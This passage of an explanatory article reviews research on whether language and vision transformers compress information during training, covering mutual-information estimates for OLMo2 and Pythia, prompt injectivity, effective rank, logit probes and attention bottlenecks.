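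The temperature is approximately 1/√(2d ln 100), where d is the number of dimensions. In a high-dimensional space, random directions are nearly perpendicular, so the cosines between them are close to zero. For a model with 5,120 dimensions, a typical cosine is about 0.014 and the temperature is about 0.005. The typical cosine is about three times the temperature for any d, which makes models of different widths comparable.

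Conklin and colleagues estimate mutual information with a label by calculating the entropy separately for the tokens with each label, then subtracting the weighted average of those entropies from the overall entropy. Suppose there are two reference directions and two equally common tokens, and soft assignment divides the tokens' vectors between the directions in shares of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). The overall distribution is (0.5, 0.5), with an entropy of 1 bit, and the entropy for each token alone is 0.47 bits. Soft assignment blurs the vectors much as added noise would, so the estimate is 0.53 bits even though the vectors identify the token perfectly.

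The full preceding text is almost always unique, so it cannot serve as a label. Conklin and colleagues instead used the current token alone, or the last two, three or four tokens including it. For the output, they used the same number of following tokens, because later predictions also affect how training shapes the current vector. They averaged the estimates over all layers to get one value for the input and one for the output at each stage of training.

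### The path of OLMo2 7B

Conklin and colleagues mainly studied OLMo2 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters (weights and biases), whose developers published intermediate versions from a training run of about 4 trillion tokens. The researchers passed 10,000 samples of web text through each version. Early in training, information about both the input and the output rose. Then, as the loss began to improve more slowly, information about the input began a decline that lasted for most of the training. During this decline, information about the output stayed roughly level with single-token labels but fell with longer ones.

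This resembles the fitting and compression phases that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported in small networks. The same path appeared with two other text collections and with 50 reference directions instead of 100. The 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo2 also followed it. The 1-billion-parameter version expanded, then oscillated and moved slowly away from the supposed optimum. Conklin and colleagues concluded that small models cannot easily compress complex data.

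Other models fit this conclusion less well. Conklin and colleagues found that Pythia 1.4B, from another open family, compressed, while the larger Pythia 6.9B was still expanding late in training. They suggest that the larger model was trained too little, since Pythia models were trained on only about 7.5% as many tokens as OLMo2. In the thesis, the overall entropy of five Pythia models with only 410 million parameters also fell late in training. Model size alone therefore does not determine whether the measured information falls.

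### Correlations with benchmark scores

Conklin and colleagues then compared 47 finished models from six families on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following. They called the ratio of output information to input information "optimality". With single-token labels, they found these rank correlations with the average benchmark score:

| Measure | Correlation |
|---|---|
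| Information about the input | −0.38 |
| Information about the output | 0.08 |
| Optimality | 0.52 |
| Information about human preference | 0.76 |

For the last measure, Conklin and colleagues used pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which human raters preferred, and estimated how well the directions of the vectors separated preferred from rejected answers. They acknowledge that the preferred answers in this dataset were often more correct or relevant. A model that distinguishes good answers from bad ones should do well on benchmarks, so the correlation of 0.76 is little evidence about compression.

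The correlation for optimality is more relevant, particularly because the researchers measured it on general web text and not on the benchmark questions. But for instruction following, the correlation was only 0.07. Models from the same family also share data and training methods, so the 47 models are not independent tests.

### Is the compression optimal?

Conklin and colleagues could not calculate the true information bottleneck curve for large vocabularies, so they used a straight line on which input and output information are equal. They acknowledge in a footnote that this bound is generally looser than the true one.

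The difference can be large. Suppose the input is a random bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the output matches it 90% of the time. A representation that copies the input contains 1 bit of information about the input and 0.53 bits about the output. It is on the true optimal curve because no representation can contain more information about the output. But its optimality score is 0.53, and no representation of this input can score above 0.64. A model that scores below 1 may therefore still be optimal, and a rising score doesn't measure how close the model is to the true curve.

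The line is not a strict bound when the labels are short. The data processing inequality guarantees the bound only if the vector depends on the labelled input alone, but attention also brings in information from earlier tokens. If a vector recorded only a word from 20 tokens earlier, and that word was about to recur, the vector could have information about the next token and none about the current one, which would make the score infinite.

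Long labels cause a different problem. If every four-token sequence occurred only once in the sample, the input label and the output label would each identify a single position in the text. The two estimates would be equal and the score would be exactly 1, even for an untrained model. Many sequences recur, but this effect could still help explain why Conklin and colleagues found that models were closer to the line with longer labels. Their comparison of model sizes used three-token labels.

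#### What the estimate can miss

The estimate can also fall because the vectors carry more information about context. If the vectors for "bank" spread out as the model learns to distinguish riverbanks from financial banks, the token predicts a vector's direction less well. The measured information about the current token then falls, although the model still represents the token. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the estimates also fell when the labels included more tokens, but even a four-token label covers only a small part of a 512-token context.

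Using directions adds another ambiguity. The vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0) point in opposite directions, but adding (0, 10) to both leaves an angle of only about 11° between them. The estimate would fall although no information was lost, since a later layer can undo the change by subtracting (0, 10). Averaging over layers also hides where a change takes place.

The resolution is also coarse, because an estimate made with 100 reference directions cannot exceed 6.6 bits. The highest value for any of the open models with single-token labels was 0.15 of this maximum, or about 1 bit, far too little to identify one token among tens of thousands.

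#### Different prompts, different vectors

Transformers probably lose no information about the exact prompt. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved that, with probability 1, different prompts produce different final vectors at the last position of a standard left-to-right transformer. This holds under mild assumptions, both for random starting weights and after any finite number of gradient steps.

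For any two different prompts, the squared distance between their final vectors is an analytic function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different final vectors. They then show that gradient descent almost never moves randomly chosen weights into the set where the distance is zero.

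The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but the researchers also ran billions of comparisons on six real language models and found no two prompts with the same vector. They could also recover the exact prompt from the vectors at all positions of a layer. Their algorithm tries possible first tokens until one reproduces the first vector, then repeats this for each later token.

If the possible prompts are the source, the final vector's mutual information with them equals their entropy throughout training. The "forgetting" in the title of Conklin and colleagues' paper is therefore better understood as a change in how strongly different features affect the vectors' directions. That change may still affect how easily later layers can use the information.

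### Effective rank during pretraining

A second group found a similar expansion and contraction with a different measure. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, calculated the effective rank of the vectors at the last token,

effective rank = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i),

where p_i is the share of the variance along the i-th principal direction. Two directions with equal variance give an effective rank of 2, while shares of 90% and 10% give 1.38.

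In OLMo and Pythia models, the effective rank collapsed at the very start of training, grew two- to threefold, then fell again. During the growth, the models' predictions came to match the frequencies of short word sequences in the training data. Most of the improvement on a test of factual questions came during the second drop. These phases also appeared in models with fewer than 1 billion parameters, which is further evidence against a simple size threshold. OLMo2 7B may have begun another round of expansion and contraction late in training.

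Li and colleagues reproduced the phases in a small linear model with two properties of language models: some classes were much more common than others, and the vectors had fewer dimensions than there were classes. The model learned the common classes first, then separated the rare ones by reusing directions that were already dominant, which concentrated the variance. Removing either property or replacing cross-entropy with squared error eliminated the contraction.

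The weaker directions still mattered after contraction. When Li and colleagues kept only the ten strongest directions in Pythia 1B, its accuracy on multiple-choice science questions fell from 83.8% to 22.5%. When they removed those ten and kept the rest, accuracy was 84.9%. A low effective rank therefore does not mean that the model has lost the information outside its main directions.

Later fine-tuning on example answers raised the rank, while reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers lowered it. After the reinforcement learning, the model solved more problems on a mathematics test than before when it had 16 attempts at each, but fewer when it had 256, probably because its answers had become less varied.

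Contraction across layers is distinct from contraction over training. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the entropy of token vectors falls towards the middle layers and then rises again. The study found that vectors in the low-entropy middle layers depended heavily on which words a text used, and that texts separated clearly by meaning only in later layers, after entropy had begun to rise. This differs from earlier work, which had located the best representations in the middle layers.

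### Irrelevant information in the output

In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) tested whether details irrelevant to a network's answer disappear by the output, using three models that process both images and text. They showed each model an image, asked a question such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image?", and told it to answer in one word. They then trained simple, mostly linear probes to recover other facts about the image.

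The probes received either the residual stream or some of the model's logits, the scores that it gives to possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities. The results for Qwen3-VL-8B on artificial scenes of coloured objects were typical:

| Input to the probe | Colour of the object in question | Material of the object in question | Number of other objects (average error) |
|---|---|---|---|
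| None (baseline) | 12% | 50% | 2.00 |
| Best layer of the residual stream | 85% | 84% | 0.60 |
| Top 2 logits | 14% | 50% | 1.78 |
| Top 30 to 40 logits | 84% | 62% | 1.51 |
| Top 500 to 600 logits | 85% | 82% | 0.84 |

Probes could recover little about these details from the top two logits, for "yes" and "no", but a great deal from larger sets. Many questions named the object's colour, so a probe could partly recover the colour from the question instead of the image. But probes could also recover the number of other objects, which was never in the question, and properties of the object that the question left out. In ordinary photographs, a probe using several hundred logits could detect whether a person was present with 92% accuracy, compared with 94% from the residual stream, even though the question was about something else.

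Some commercial services show users the 20 highest logits. The probes did worse with only those 20 but still recovered many details better than chance. This creates a privacy risk, because the answer to an unrelated question could reveal sensitive information from a user's image.

The result is evidence against the idea that these models reduce an image to what the question requires. It is compatible with a weaker kind of compression, in which the answer carries little irrelevant detail while the rest of the output carries a lot. Fedzechkina and colleagues point out that it is unclear what a general-purpose model should keep, because it may have to answer a follow-up question or describe the whole image. They studied the models only after training, so their experiment does not show whether training reduced the irrelevant information.

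### Limiting what attention can write

Researchers can limit information flow while a network learns, rather than estimate it after training. Murphy (2026) did this in *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, using a small vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and gives each patch its own residual stream. The network had 12 blocks with three attention heads each. Murphy placed a bottleneck between each of the 36 heads and the stream that received its update.

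Each bottleneck turns the update Δ into a Gaussian distribution, draws a random message z from it, and decodes the message into a new update. Training minimises

classification loss + β Σ D[q(z|Δ) ‖ p(z)],

where q(z|Δ) is the distribution of the message, p(z) is a standard Gaussian that does not depend on the image, and the sum covers all heads and patches. Here a larger β means stronger compression, the opposite of its role in the original information bottleneck.

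For a one-number message with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the divergence D is

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) nats.

A message with μ = 0 and σ = 1 has a penalty of zero and carries no information, while one with μ = 1 and σ = 1 has a penalty of half a nat. The average penalty is an upper limit on the mutual information between the update and the message. Later layers receive only the noisy message, so the limit applies to the information the network uses.

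On photographs from 100 classes, a network without attention classified 69.2% correctly, and an ordinary vision transformer classified 78.2%. The accuracies of the networks with bottlenecks covered most of the range between these two. About one nat of information for every ten patches improved accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points, and about one nat per patch added roughly 2 more. With β = 0, the network was still about a point less accurate than the ordinary transformer, probably because of the bottlenecks themselves.

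All 36 heads were active at β = 0.01, four at β = 4, and only one at β = 10, the strongest restriction shown in detail. That one head's messages seemed to mark patches that were part of a repeated pattern. To test this, Murphy copied a patch to 4, 16 or 64 other places in the image, and the message changed more as the number of copies grew. Networks trained from two other random starts also had an active head that seemed to respond to repetition.

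Accuracy in these networks generally improved when attention could carry more information, so the experiment does not suggest that compression helps generalisation. It shows how much a network can achieve with little communication between patches, but does not show how much communication an ordinary transformer uses. The bottlenecks also leave each patch's own stream unrestricted, so a network can severely limit communication and still retain everything about the individual patches.
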